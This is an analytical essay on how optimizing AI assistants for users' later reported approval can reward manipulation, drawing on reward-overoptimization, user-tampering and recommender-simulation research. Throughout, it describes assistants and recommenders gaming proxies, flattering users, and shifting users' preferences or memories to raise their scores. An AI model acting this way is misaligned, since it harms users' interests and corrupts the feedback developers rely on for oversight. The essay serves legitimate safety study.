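# Goodhart risks of optimizing AI assistants for users' reported endorsement

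## What it means to optimize an assistant for users' later approval

*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini et al., 2024) defines an advanced AI assistant as an artificial agent with a natural-language interface that plans and carries out actions for a user, in line with the user's expectations. ChatGPT and Claude are examples. Developers train such systems partly on people's ratings, most of which are given within moments of a response. A developer can also ask users days or weeks later whether relying on the assistant was good for them. Their replies are their *reported endorsement*, and a developer optimizes for it by choosing or training assistants so that more users reply favorably. The risk is that an assistant can earn a favorable reply either by helping the user or by influencing how the user looks back on the experience, and the developer can't tell which from the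 reply alone.

Take a project manager who leans on an assistant for the whole of March. It drafts her weekly reports. In the evenings she asks it whether to accept a job in another city, and how to answer her brother after a quarrel. She accepts the job. In April a message appears in the app: "Are you glad you relied on it?" She taps yes. Perhaps the reports were good and the job suits her. Perhaps the job is a poor one, and the assistant told her so warmly and so often that she had chosen well that she now believes it. (Or she moved last week and has no idea yet.)

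Her habits are not unusual. In *LLMs as Oracles*, Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026) analyzed 140,834 messages that 52 people had donated from their chat histories. In personal matters, the role users most often gave the model was decision-maker, meaning they asked it to choose. When asked beforehand how they used AI, the same people had collectively ranked that role fourth.

### Why ask later at all

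The easiest ways to measure a product use its logs, which record minutes spent, messages sent and the days each user returned. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI says it does not measure success by time spent or clicks, and that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. The company does track whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, reasoning that they return to what is useful. That inference is shaky, since people also return to things that do them no good.

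A large randomized trial shows how the two can diverge. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had 2,028 British adults talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the model's internal activations to make some versions warm and friend-like and others cold and formal. Participants rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale at the first session, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. Yet the warm versions increased people's sadness at parting from the chatbot and their intention to seek AI companionship in future, and the month of use had no discernible benefit for psychosocial health. Participants returned on a schedule set by the study, so it provides little evidence about whether they would have returned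 voluntarily. But a product team that measured only whether people wanted more would have seen these results as good news.

Ratings given on the spot can also miss effects that build up over weeks. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe a user who keeps asking for reassurance about ambiguous romantic signals. The comforting reply ("They're probably just busy") is not wrong on any one evening, and a rater who sees only that evening will prefer it. Over several weeks, though, repeated reassurance can delay an honest look at the situation. *Position* proposes opt-in follow-ups days or weeks later, first to evaluate assistants and then, once researchers have validated the measures, to train them.

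Judging an assistant by users' later approval seems to have two advantages. It lets the user set the standard of success, where an expert's checklist of well-being might override her values, and it gives consequences time to appear, which a thumbs-up does not. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company's Claude models should behave, uses a similar standard to distinguish good from bad dependence. It accepts the kind of reliance a person "would endorse on reflection". Someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, in which case dependence is fine, but it is a different matter if she has said she wants to improve.

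"Would endorse on reflection" describes a hypothetical judgment, whereas a survey records what people do say, given what they know and remember. Users who have not seen their own records may therefore endorse habits they don't know they have. In the study by Cheng and colleagues, only 12 of the 52 donors had correctly named their own most frequent use. After seeing a report on their histories, 23 said they used AI more than they would like, 25 said the amount was about right, and 4 said they used it less than they would like. It is unclear how many would have said so without the report, but 35 of the 52 expressed surprise at it.

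Anderson and colleagues also address the objection that follow-ups will be biased, sparse and invasive of privacy. They answer that developers already optimize for engagement and retention, which shape people's lives without any audit, and that the follow-ups should collect as little data as possible from people who have agreed to them. That answer is reasonable when the survey is used for evaluation but weaker when it is used for training, because collecting less data from fewer people makes the signal even sparser.

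### Approval, endorsement and benefit

*Immediate approval* is a user's reaction during a conversation or right after it, such as a thumbs-up, a heart, or an end-of-session rating. Reported endorsement comes from a *retrospective survey*, sent once the consequences of use have had time to appear. Actual benefit is the difference between how the user's life went and how it would have gone without the assistant. Nobody, including the user, observes how it would have gone without the assistant.

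Any two of them can differ. The project manager might give a thumbs-down to a blunt critique of her report and be grateful for it in April. She might also be grateful then for advice that made her miss a better job she never heard about. *Manipulated endorsement* is endorsement that is high because the assistant shaped her judgment, not because she gained anything. This is narrower than error, since people also misjudge their past choices without any help. It also differs from *sycophancy*, which means agreeing with, flattering or validating a user at the expense of accuracy or useful criticism. Sycophancy can win immediate approval without changing what she thinks a month later.

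Studies often blur these quantities. Kirk and colleagues conclude that short-term preferences overestimate people's long-term approval of relationship-seeking behavior, but their engagement scores were ratings given after each session over a month. The scores show that immediate approval declined, not how people judged the month in retrospect. *Tailored to you* (2026) comes closer to a retrospective survey. After five days of conversations, participants rated their agreement with statements that sharing personal information with the AI had been the right decision, that they regretted it, and that they would do it again. However, five days leaves little time for a disclosure to do harm.

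A single yes or no also doesn't show what the person is judging. In *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), a study of 20 people using an AI agent, some participants rated the agent's work a success while regretting that it had acted without their authorization. Someone with both reactions could honestly answer the April question yes or no.

### How a rating changes an assistant

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) describes how it was used to train InstructGPT, an early model of this kind. Developers start with a fine-tuned language model. People compare its answers to the same request and mark which they prefer. Developers then train a second language model, the *reward model*, to predict those preferences as a number. The assistant generates answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the assistant to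 make high-scoring answers more likely. The algorithm keeps each step small because a large update based on a noisy estimate can wreck the model. Developers can then collect new ratings of the improved assistant's answers, refine the reward model and repeat the process.

Developers use a reward model because people can't rate every answer that training produces. The reward model is a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for what the developer cares about. Lambert writes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that when an assistant is optimized too hard against this proxy, the training reward typically keeps rising while real quality peaks and then declines. The assistant does get better at what the reward model scores, for instance by giving long, confident-sounding answers that help no more than shorter ones. This differs from ordinary overfitting, in which a model memorizes its training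 examples. Lambert's example of a harmful outcome is the ChatGPT update of April 2025, which made the assistant excessively flattering.

To train on endorsement, a developer would replace the side-by-side comparisons with the answers from April. The reward model would then predict, from the conversations in March, whether this user will say that she is glad. A single yes covers several hundred replies and doesn't show which of them led to it. Anderson and colleagues call this a credit-assignment problem and note that training drifts toward whatever signal is plentiful. The user's next message is one such signal. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) extracts a training signal from follow-ups, such as a complaint that the assistant ignored an instruction, and describes the model as better aligned "in hindsight". That hindsight spans a single turn, so this signal is also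 immediate.

### Three uses of a survey score

The danger depends on how a company uses the answers it collects. The company can treat the score as a *monitoring metric*, which staff watch but don't use to train the assistant or choose between versions. It can make the score a *release gate*, testing several versions on users and shipping the one that scores best. Or it can make the score a *training reward*, so that every update pushes the assistant toward replies likely to get a yes.

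*Optimization pressure* is how strongly a system is selected or trained to raise a score, and it increases from monitoring to gating to training. A monitoring metric applies almost none. A gate only picks from a handful of candidates, but a company that ships a new version every month and keeps the winner each time applies a good deal of pressure over a year. If one candidate happens to influence users' judgments, the gate will favor it. Training searches a far larger space of behavior than any list of candidates. A team can easily move from one use to another without noticing. For example, if it rolls back an update because the survey score on its dashboard dipped, it has used the monitoring metric as a gate.

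### Goodhart's law in four forms

In a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone uses it for control. *Goodhart's law* now means, more generally, that a proxy tends to stop tracking its goal when it is optimized. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms by which this happens. They imagine a regulator who cares about a goal *G*, sees only a metric *M*, and selects the states of the world in which *M* exceeds some threshold. For an endorsement survey, the regulator is the company, *G* is benefit to users, and *M* is the survey score.

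Noise alone is enough to cause *regressional* Goodhart. If *M* = *G* + noise, selecting for a high *M* also selects for noise that happens to raise the score, so *G* will predictably fall short of *M*. If ten versions help users equally, the one with the best survey score is the one whose respondents happened to be in a better mood. This affects every imperfect metric, but it is fairly mild because, in the simple model, a higher score still means a higher expected benefit.

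*Extremal* Goodhart arises when selection pushes the system outside the range in which the relationship between the proxy and the goal was observed. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds its design limits. Among today's assistants, the more reassuring ones might both score higher and serve people better, but one with an extremely high score might reassure a user who should reverse course. *Embedded Agency* (2019) notes that this variant is harder to anticipate than regressional Goodhart because behavior changes sharply as the system scales up.

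*Causal* Goodhart occurs when an intervention changes the metric, or something linked to it, without advancing the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives answer length as an example. Informative answers tend to be long, so a reward model may learn to favor length, and training then produces longer answers that are no better. In surveys, suppose users who benefited tend to remember specific successes. If the company has the assistant send everyone a cheerful digest of successes the day before the questionnaire, reported approval could rise even if users benefited no more than before.

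*Adversarial* Goodhart involves a second agent with its own goals. In one form, the "cobra effect", a regulator rewards an agent for raising a metric, and the agent raises it in a way the regulator didn't intend. The name comes from a perhaps legendary bounty on dead cobras in colonial India that led people to breed them. An assistant rewarded for the April yes could spend March persuading the project manager that all its advice had turned out well. This is *user tampering*, raising one's reward by changing the person whose judgment sets it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) did not account for adversarial effects because its models were too weak to produce them, and it warned that its results might not hold for stronger models.

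Manheim and Garrabrant note that the variants often occur together. With surveys, there is no sharp line between the causal and adversarial ones. If a product manager invents the cheerful digest, the failure is causal. If training produces the same trick because it raises the reward, the failure looks much more like the cobra case, even though nobody at the company wanted it.

### The nearest experiment so far

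No experiment published by early December 2026 appears to have trained a deployed assistant on what real users say weeks later about having relied on it. The closest one involved Ash, a mental-health chatbot from Slingshot AI. In *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation*, Zhu, Cahn and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict, from a conversation so far, what the user would do next, such as voice an insight, agree, complain, or come back within some number of days. They combined 26 of these predictions into one score, used it to pick better and worse versions of the chatbot's replies, and trained the chatbot on the pairs. In a three-week live test with about 6,700 users in each group, the share of users returning after one day rose by 2.15 percentage points, and the share returning after seven days rose by 2.60.

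Zhu and colleagues settled for measuring whether users returned, which is not the same as endorsement. They would have preferred to track changes on the PHQ-9, a standard depression questionnaire, but surveys burden users and dropout biases the results, whereas the system logs returns automatically. A survey of endorsement would have the same problems.

Zhu and colleagues' simulations, in which a second model played the user, also show how such a proxy fails. Rewarding the chatbot only for user agreement captured 95% of the full score's gain in predicted return. But under policies optimized for agreement and appreciation, the simulated users wrote shorter messages and showed fewer signs of distress because they disclosed less, not because they were doing better. The results also depended on the method of optimization. User insight rose when the researchers used the 26-part score only to choose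 among candidate replies. It fell when they made the score the reward in full reinforcement learning, which also increased disengagement and lengthened the chatbot's replies from 116 words to 253 with little added content.

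## Theory: why rewarding later judgments rewards influencing them

A survey sent weeks after a conversation can fail much as Zhu and colleagues' score did, because the assistant has had those weeks to affect the person answering.

### Two routes to a favorable answer

The argument fits in a small causal diagram. The assistant's replies in March come first and the project manager's answer in April comes last. On one route between them, the replies change how much she benefits, and the benefit changes her answer. On the other, the replies change the standards she judges by, what she remembers, or what she believes would have happened otherwise, and those change her answer too. For small changes the two routes roughly add up:

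change in answer ≈ (weight of benefit × change in benefit) + (weight of outlook × change in outlook)

Here "outlook" covers her standards, memory and beliefs. The training algorithm receives only the total, so if the manager tends to be more glad in April when the assistant told her in March how brave her move was, training makes that kind of remark more common, just as it does useful corrections to her reports.

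Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, use diagrams of this kind to define user tampering for recommenders, the systems that choose which articles or posts a person sees. An agent has an *instrumental control incentive* over a variable if the variable lies on a path from the agent's decision to its reward. Some of these paths are intended, such as the one that runs through a record of articles the user liked. The worrying one runs from a recommendation to the user's opinions, then to her later clicks, then to the reward. User tampering is *learnable* if the agent can raise its reward by shifting those opinions. The agent *exploits* it if it makes a recommendation that the same training would not have produced if recommendations had no effect on opinions. Nobody can run that comparison on real people, but it gives the charge of user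 tampering a precise meaning.

Training can reinforce flattering retellings even if the assistant has no intent to influence users. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes incentive from intent. A system has an incentive to do something if doing it raises the reward in training, and it has intent if it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how the behavior serves its objective. An incentive doesn't guarantee the behavior, because the system may have too little data or capability to discover it, or too little influence over people to gain much by trying.

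The second route would be harmless if people's standards were fixed, but there is good reason to think they aren't. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, review evidence that people partly form their preferences while acting and while answering questions about them. After a choice, for instance, people often come to value the chosen option more, especially if they had no firm preference beforehand. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) describes experiments in which rewording the question shifted raters' expressed preferences toward a model the researchers had picked in advance. Those raters were comparing behaviors on the spot, so the result concerns immediate judgments, but the wording of a survey question in April could also influence the answers.

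### Recommenders that change their users

Kasirzadeh and Evans built a small simulation to test whether a standard algorithm would find the second route. A recommender offers a simulated user 30 political articles, one at a time, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and earns a point for each click. A "strong left" user starts with a 40% chance of clicking a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking either other kind. A "moderate left" user starts at 30% for left-wing articles, 25% for centrist ones and 10% for right-wing ones. Two right-wing users mirror these, and a centrist clicks 40% of centrist articles and 20% of the rest. When a partisan user sees an article from the opposing side, she becomes more likely to click articles from her own side, up to a ceiling of 75%. This rule is a heavily simplified model based on evidence that exposure to opposing views on social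 media can polarize people.

They trained the recommender with Q-learning, a method that estimates the long-run reward of each action in each situation. It could see the record of clicks but not the underlying probabilities. With left-wing users, the trained recommender spent roughly the first quarter of the sequence on centrist and left-wing articles, which identified the user's leaning. In the second quarter it mostly showed right-wing articles, which these users rarely clicked. For the second half it switched to left-wing articles, which they now clicked more often. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It showed the centrist user what she already liked, since no article could change her preferences. The pattern also held for partisan users who had not appeared in training.

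A crude alternative, which recommended at random for the first third of the sequence and then stuck with the most successful source, earned similar rewards, yet repeated training runs still converged on the polarizing policy. So tampering need not earn much more reward than a policy that doesn't tamper for an algorithm to settle on it. But the researchers built the polarization effect into the simulation, and the reward was clicks, a form of immediate feedback. The simulation is good evidence that an algorithm will exploit such an effect if it exists, but it provides almost no evidence about how strong the effect is in real users.

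A second simulation measured how much worse off the influence left users by their own earlier standards. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, represented each user's preferences as a direction on a circle. All users started near 130 degrees. Users with preferences near 80 or 270 degrees chose less randomly, so a recommender could get more engagement from them. Users also drifted toward preferences they expected to be easy to satisfy, given what the recommender had been showing them. The researchers adapted this rule from an economic model of how people choose their preferences.

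They then compared a *myopic* recommender, which maximized engagement one step at a time, with one that used reinforcement learning to maximize engagement over the whole sequence. They scored both by users' current preferences, their initial preferences, and the preferences they would have developed if the recommendations had been random.

| Preferences used to score the recommendations | Myopic | Long-horizon |
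|---|---|---|
| Current | 5.71 | 7.49 |
| Initial | 1.99 | −0.08 |
| As they would have developed under random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 |

The long-horizon recommender was 31% better by the first measure, but what it delivered was worth about nothing by the users' original preferences. If a company surveyed these users at the end, it would be relying on the same judgment that produced the 7.49.

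The myopic recommender moved preferences in the same direction, but less. Adding a penalty for such shifts reduced them, but also reduced engagement somewhat. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they chose a setting in which a long-horizon system would act on the incentive, and that real settings may differ. They also consider initial preferences a crude standard, since people often change their minds for good reasons.

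### Which self should judge

If a user's standards change between March and April, someone has to decide which month's verdict counts. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) formalizes this problem. Reinforcement learning usually assumes one fixed reward function *R*, which assigns a number to each step. The paper replaces it with a family of functions *R*<sub>θ</sub>, where θ is the user's cognitive state, which includes her preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects her evaluations. The system's actions can change θ, so the same step can have a different reward for her after the change than before it.

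Their main example is Bob, whose AI can expose him to conspiracy theories or leave him alone. At first, Bob rates exposure at −100. Exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates further exposure at +100. Suppose the system maximizes *real-time reward*, which scores each step by Bob's preferences at that step. Over three steps, exposing him every time scores −100 and then +100 twice, for a total of +100, so the system would do this even though Bob objected at the outset.

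A retrospective survey resembles a different objective, *final reward*, which adds up *R*<sub>θ</sub> over all the steps using only the person's last θ. The incentive to influence is worse here, because exposing Bob maximizes the reward even if the system acts only once. Bob scores the outcome after he has been converted, and his earlier objection isn't counted. Carroll and colleagues call this a "carte blanche" for influence. In another of their examples, closer to an assistant's ordinary work, Alice asks for help to eat more healthily. The assistant learns that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than encouraging her to eat well, and in the end she sincerely reports that she is satisfied.

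They classify ordinary training on human feedback as similar to final reward, since raters judge an answer after reading it. Those raters judge only moments after asking, so their ratings measure immediate approval. An April survey comes weeks later, and the assistant may have been talking to the user throughout that time.

An obvious remedy is to judge everything by the user's initial standards, an objective called *initial reward*, but this can harm the user. In an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he will hate it once he becomes one. An assistant that maximizes initial reward will push him into poetry and keep him there, however miserable he becomes. The objective can also lock in a bad starting point. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences, the best policy under this objective is to keep him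 one. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, and each has a drawback of this sort.

| Objective | Whose judgment counts | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The user at each moment | Over long periods, changing the user can pay |
| Final reward | The user at the end | Earlier selves have no say |
| Initial reward | The user at the start | Locks in early views, and can make the later user miserable |
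| Natural-shifts reward | The user as she would have become without the system | Gives up on helping her grow beyond that, and can still reward influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | The user at each moment, provided the system leaves her development unchanged | Often allows only inaction |
| Myopic reward | The user now, counting one step | Less capable, and can still reward influence |
| Privileged reward | One set of values that the designer considers correct | The designer has to choose, and can choose badly |
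| ParetoUD | Every self the user could become, all of whom must find the system at least as good as inaction | Often allows only inaction |

Tutors and therapy chatbots are meant to influence people, so the simpler rule of forbidding all influence would defeat their purpose. The mathematics also doesn't separate good influence from bad. Carroll and colleagues point out that Bob's story can be retold with the same numbers so that the influence seems desirable. An assistant that taught the project manager to judge her own reports more strictly would also change her outlook. If she then judged the assistant's drafts more strictly too, its survey score would fall. A reward based on her survey answers therefore favors making her easier to please and can discourage teaching her to be more discerning.

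### How long to wait before asking

These incentives depend on when the survey goes out. Suppose a company is choosing among three versions of an assistant and measures benefit and survey ratings on the same ten-point scale. Policy H is honest. It gives the user a benefit of 6, and she rates it 6 whenever she is surveyed. Policy P overpromises. It gives a benefit of 3, but she rates it 8 at first and 3 a week later, once she has seen the outcome. Policy S gives a benefit of 4 and starts with a rating of 4, but it keeps reframing the experience for her ("look how far you've come"), which raises her rating by 0.75 a week.

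| Policy | Benefit | Immediate rating | After one week | After four weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H | 6 | **6** | **6** | **6** |
| P | 3 | **8** | 3 | 3 |
| S | 4 | 4 | 4.75 | **7** |

P wins an immediate survey, H wins a one-week survey, and S wins a four-week survey. Delaying the survey stops P from winning, but too long a delay lets S win. S overtakes H when 4 + 0.75*w* exceeds 6, where *w* is the number of weeks, which happens after about 19 days. The company gets the right answer, H, only if it surveys users between the end of the first week and about day 19, and in practice it knows neither date.

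In this example, the late survey still does better than the immediate one, since S is worth 4 to the user and P is worth 3, but that result depends on the numbers chosen. A version worth only 2 that raised its rating by 1.25 a week would also reach 7 in four weeks.

There may also be no good date. If P's outcome took three weeks to appear, P would lead until then, and S would already have reached 6.25 and passed H. This is a serious problem for advice whose results come slowly, such as whether to take a job in another city. Averaging weekly surveys only postpones the problem. If the company averages every rating from the first day through week five, H still wins, with 6 against 5.875 for S, but by week six S averages 6.25.

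Carroll and colleagues' 2024 paper includes a theorem along these lines for real-time reward, in a simplified world where the user has two possible outlooks and can't return to the first after leaving it. If the system can earn a higher average reward after changing her outlook than it ever could without changing it, then changing it is optimal over a long enough period, because the system loses reward only once in making the change and the gains continue.

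They identify three effects of a longer horizon. It makes slow kinds of influence possible, gives the benefits of influence time to outweigh its initial losses, and exposes influence that backfires. S benefits from the first two effects, and P suffers from the third. They note that YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait, which gets clicks but erodes trust over time.

The case for waiting is still strong where P is the main danger, as with the reassurance Anderson and colleagues describe or the warm chatbots Kirk and colleagues tested, which appealed most at first. Whether S is a comparable danger depends on how far an assistant can move people's judgments. If reframing could never add more than 1.5 points, S would rise no higher than 5.5 and a late survey would be safe from S.

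### Does training on single replies avoid the problem?

One might object that S could never arise in practice. If each update rewards a single reply for the reaction it gets, a reply in March isn't rewarded for what the user thinks in April, so the assistant has no incentive to influence her over time. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) prove a version of this in *MONA*. They show that an agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning on the sum of its future rewards has an incentive to control all later states and rewards, while a myopic agent has an incentive to control only the current ones.

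In one experiment, a language model first wrote test cases for a programming problem and was then rewarded for writing code that passed them. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests. It earned high reward, but its code did badly on better tests that the researchers had held back. Under the researchers' myopic method, it wrote useful tests and better code. The tests resemble a user's standards because the model shapes them early and has to meet them later.

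The first limit of this protection is that some influence, such as clickbait or flattery, works in a single step. Farquhar and colleagues say that their method cannot fix sycophancy, and that the agent still has an incentive to mislead whoever is rating the current step.

The protection also depends on the source of the reward. In their method, an overseer rewards an action based on a prediction of how useful it will be, without waiting for the outcome. When they let approval depend on actual outcomes, multi-step reward hacking could return even though the optimization was still myopic. An April survey answer is an actual outcome. If a developer used it to score each March reply, the score would include the effects of everything that followed from that reply, including any change in the user's outlook, even if the developer updated on one reply at a time.

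Selection outside the training loop can also bring back long-term incentives. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) study systems that improve their results by changing their own future inputs, for example by changing which people use a service or what they like. They call an incentive *hidden* if the learner behaves as though it weren't there, and they designed simple tests to see what makes the learner act on it. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) similarly treats users and language models as a two-sided system in which the model influences the inputs it later receives.

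In one test, a learner repeatedly plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers its current reward by half a point and raises its next reward by a full point. A myopic learner, which counts only the current reward, should therefore always defect, and ordinary myopic learners did. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Each learner was still myopic, but the populations often came to cooperate, particularly when they were large and replacements were frequent. This happened because the replacement step selected learners whose earlier moves had raised their later rewards.

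Even without an outer loop, myopia was hard to guarantee. A Q-learning agent that was supposed to ignore the future kept cooperating 80 to 90% of the time in three of five runs. The agent usually repeated its last move, so it tended to cooperate just after it had cooperated, when rewards were higher. This led it to overestimate the value of cooperating.

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender scored on predicting clicks. Population-based training made its predictions more accurate, and users' interests shifted faster and further. The extra shift appeared only among recommenders with more than 60% accuracy, which suggests that weak systems may look safe because they can't yet exploit the incentive. These are toy models. The policy in the dilemma was a single adjustable number, and the simulated users changed because the researchers programmed them to.

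If a company trains its assistant one reply at a time, then ships whichever version has the best April scores, its choice between versions acts as a much slower outer optimization loop. Carroll, Chan and colleagues similarly argue that repeatedly retraining and tuning recommenders might favor long-term manipulative strategies even if each model optimizes a short-term metric.

Training on single replies is no longer the only approach. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) describes a production recommender with rewards based on whether a user returns within a set time. For language models, *Long-term Measurements* (2026) recommends collecting preferences over longer periods and turning long-term measures into training rewards, arguing that current methods don't account for how preferences can degrade. That would help against P, but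 without some check on how the preferences changed, it would also reward S.

Longer training doesn't fix a poor proxy, either. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), researchers trained a chatbot on conversations of up to four chatbot replies with a simulated patient. The reward model's score, a prediction of immediate approval, rose throughout training, while MindEval, a separate measure of performance, rose and then fell. The chatbot had learned some of the same tricks as in single-reply training, such as asking several questions in one message.

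## Theory: how the strength of optimization changes what a survey score means

MindEval rose before it fell, so the early part of that training did some good. Selecting for a survey score can follow the same pattern. What a rise in the score means depends on how hard the company has selected for it and on what can raise it besides benefit to users.

### Benefit plus everything else

Suppose a company surveys the users of each version of its assistant and averages the answers. Write the average for one version as

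*E* = *B* + *M*

where *E* is reported endorsement, *B* is benefit, and *M* is everything else that moves the answers. *M* includes both the assistant's influence on users' judgments and plain error.

Now let *B* and *M* vary independently from version to version, each normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The company tests *n* versions and ships the one with the highest *E* (best-of-*n*). The table shows how far the winner exceeds the average version. The last column shows how far this choice departs from picking at random, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. For best-of-*n*, it equals log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n* nats. When the candidates are replies from one model, the KL divergence measures how far the distribution of selected replies is from that model's original distribution.

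| Versions tested (*n*) | Gain in score *E* | Gain in benefit *B* | Distance (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 1.46 | 0.73 | 0.64 |
| 5 | 1.64 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.84 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 5.91 |

Half of each gain in the score is a real gain in benefit, however many versions the company tests, but returns diminish quickly. Testing 16 versions instead of 4 adds only 0.52 to benefit.

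The share is a half because *B* and *M* have equal spreads. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* derives the general formula, Var(*B*) / (Var(*B*) + Var(*M*)). If *M* has twice the standard deviation of *B*, only a fifth of the gain is real. This is regressional Goodhart, the mild kind, in which the company overstates its progress but doesn't go backward.

### Rare, extreme influence

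That reassuring result depends on the normal distribution, under which extreme values almost never occur. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of exceeding *x* shrinks more slowly than any exponential as *x* grows. If *B* stays as before but *M* exceeds *x* with probability 1/*x*³ for any *x* above 1, a few versions are extraordinarily persuasive. Versions that score above 3 are roughly the top tenth, and their benefit averages 1.3 standard deviations above the norm. The average falls to 0.3 for the top thousandth, which score above 10. It falls to 0.03 for the top millionth, which score above 100, so a company that selects this strongly gets a version that is almost exactly average at helping people.

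Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved the general result in *Catastrophic Goodhart* for error that is independent of benefit. If the error has a sufficiently heavier tail than benefit, the average benefit of versions scoring above a threshold approaches that of unselected versions as the threshold rises. If the error's tail is light enough and benefit has no upper limit, average benefit grows without bound.

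Developers often restrain training with a *KL penalty*, which lowers the reward as the assistant moves away from its starting model. Kwa and colleagues show that this can fail when the reward has a heavy tail. An assistant can leave nearly all its behavior unchanged but very occasionally do something with an enormous score. If it does things that score above *t* with probability *c*/*t*, its average score rises by roughly *c*, while the KL divergence, and therefore the penalty, shrinks toward zero as *t* grows.

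Survey answers have a fixed maximum, which gives some protection. Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward rules out this particular failure. But a reward model's output typically has no fixed maximum, so a developer who trains on *predicted* endorsement may bring back the extreme values that the survey scale excluded.

Kwa and colleagues tested whether scores from real reward models have heavy tails, using two open models trained to predict immediate approval. On text written by a language model, the larger one's scores looked roughly normal. The researchers also searched for inputs with extreme scores and found little to exploit. An assistant that used the highest-scoring input they found in 1% of its replies would have moved 13 nats from its starting model and raised its average score by less than 0.03. These results are mildly reassuring about two small models, but they are little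 evidence of how persuasive an assistant could become over a month of conversation.

Best-of-*n* is also less exposed to extreme scores than penalized training. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) shows that for one class of tails, including some heavy ones, the average score of the best of *n* candidates can grow no faster than a power of log *n*. A company that picks from a handful of candidates will seldom encounter extreme scores.

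### Influence that costs benefit

The good outcome for light tails requires *B* and *M* to be independent, and Kwa and colleagues say that real errors probably aren't. In an assistant they compete, since a reply that devotes more of its length to reassuring the user has less room for criticism. Let *s* be the amount of reassurance, and suppose that benefit is 2*s* − *s*² while influence adds 4*s*.

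| Reassurance *s* | Benefit *B* | Influence *M* | Score *E* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| 2 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| 3 | −3 | 12 | 9 |

A little reassurance helps users, so the first step raises both the score and the benefit. After that, the score keeps rising while the benefit falls. At the highest possible score, *s* = 3, users are worse off than if the assistant had offered no reassurance. The last column does not show where the benefit starts to fall.

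A rise and fall can also occur when scores are perfectly normal. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, study a system that writes *n* answers to a problem and submits the one its reward model scores highest. Suppose wrong answers score lower on average but vary more. With few answers, the higher average tends to win. With many, the wider spread does, because the top of a large sample comes from the tail. The best correct and best incorrect scores draw level at roughly

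*n*\* = exp[(difference in means)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²)]

If honest versions have an average survey score of 6 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and manipulative ones average 5 with a standard deviation of 1, then *n*\* is about 7. If the manipulative versions had a standard deviation of 0.75 instead, *n*\* would be about 3,000. A company is unlikely to know the standard deviations well enough to tell these cases apart. Head-to-head tests wouldn't reveal the risk either, since an honest version would beat a manipulative one more than 80% of the time in both cases.

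Direct evidence about the top of the score range would help. *Whether or Where?* (2026) proposes using an audit set, a sample of candidates whose true quality is known, to check whether quality still rises with rank by score. For an endorsement survey, this would mean measuring benefit independently of the survey, particularly for the versions that users endorse most.

### Experiments on overoptimization

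The best-known measurements date from 2022 and used models from the GPT-3 family. Because human ratings at every stage would have cost too much, the researchers behind *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* let a reward model with 6 billion parameters play the human. This "gold" model labeled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers trained smaller reward models on most of those labels, optimized answers against the small models, and then checked the answers with the gold one. The small models' scores kept climbing while the gold score peaked and declined. With *d* as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score followed

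- best-of-*n*: *d*(α − β*d*)
- reinforcement learning: *d*(α − β log *d*)

Here α sets the early gain and β the later loss. For best-of-*n* the peak is at *d* = α/(2β). The researchers settled on the first formula using results up to *n* = 1,000, and it also predicted later results up to 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so their curves turned down later and more gently. A KL penalty did no better than stopping training early. Simple normal noise can't make the gold score fall, so the researchers attributed the decline mostly to extremal Goodhart.

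The reward models, whatever their size, did hardly better than chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. This matters especially for surveys, which yield few answers.

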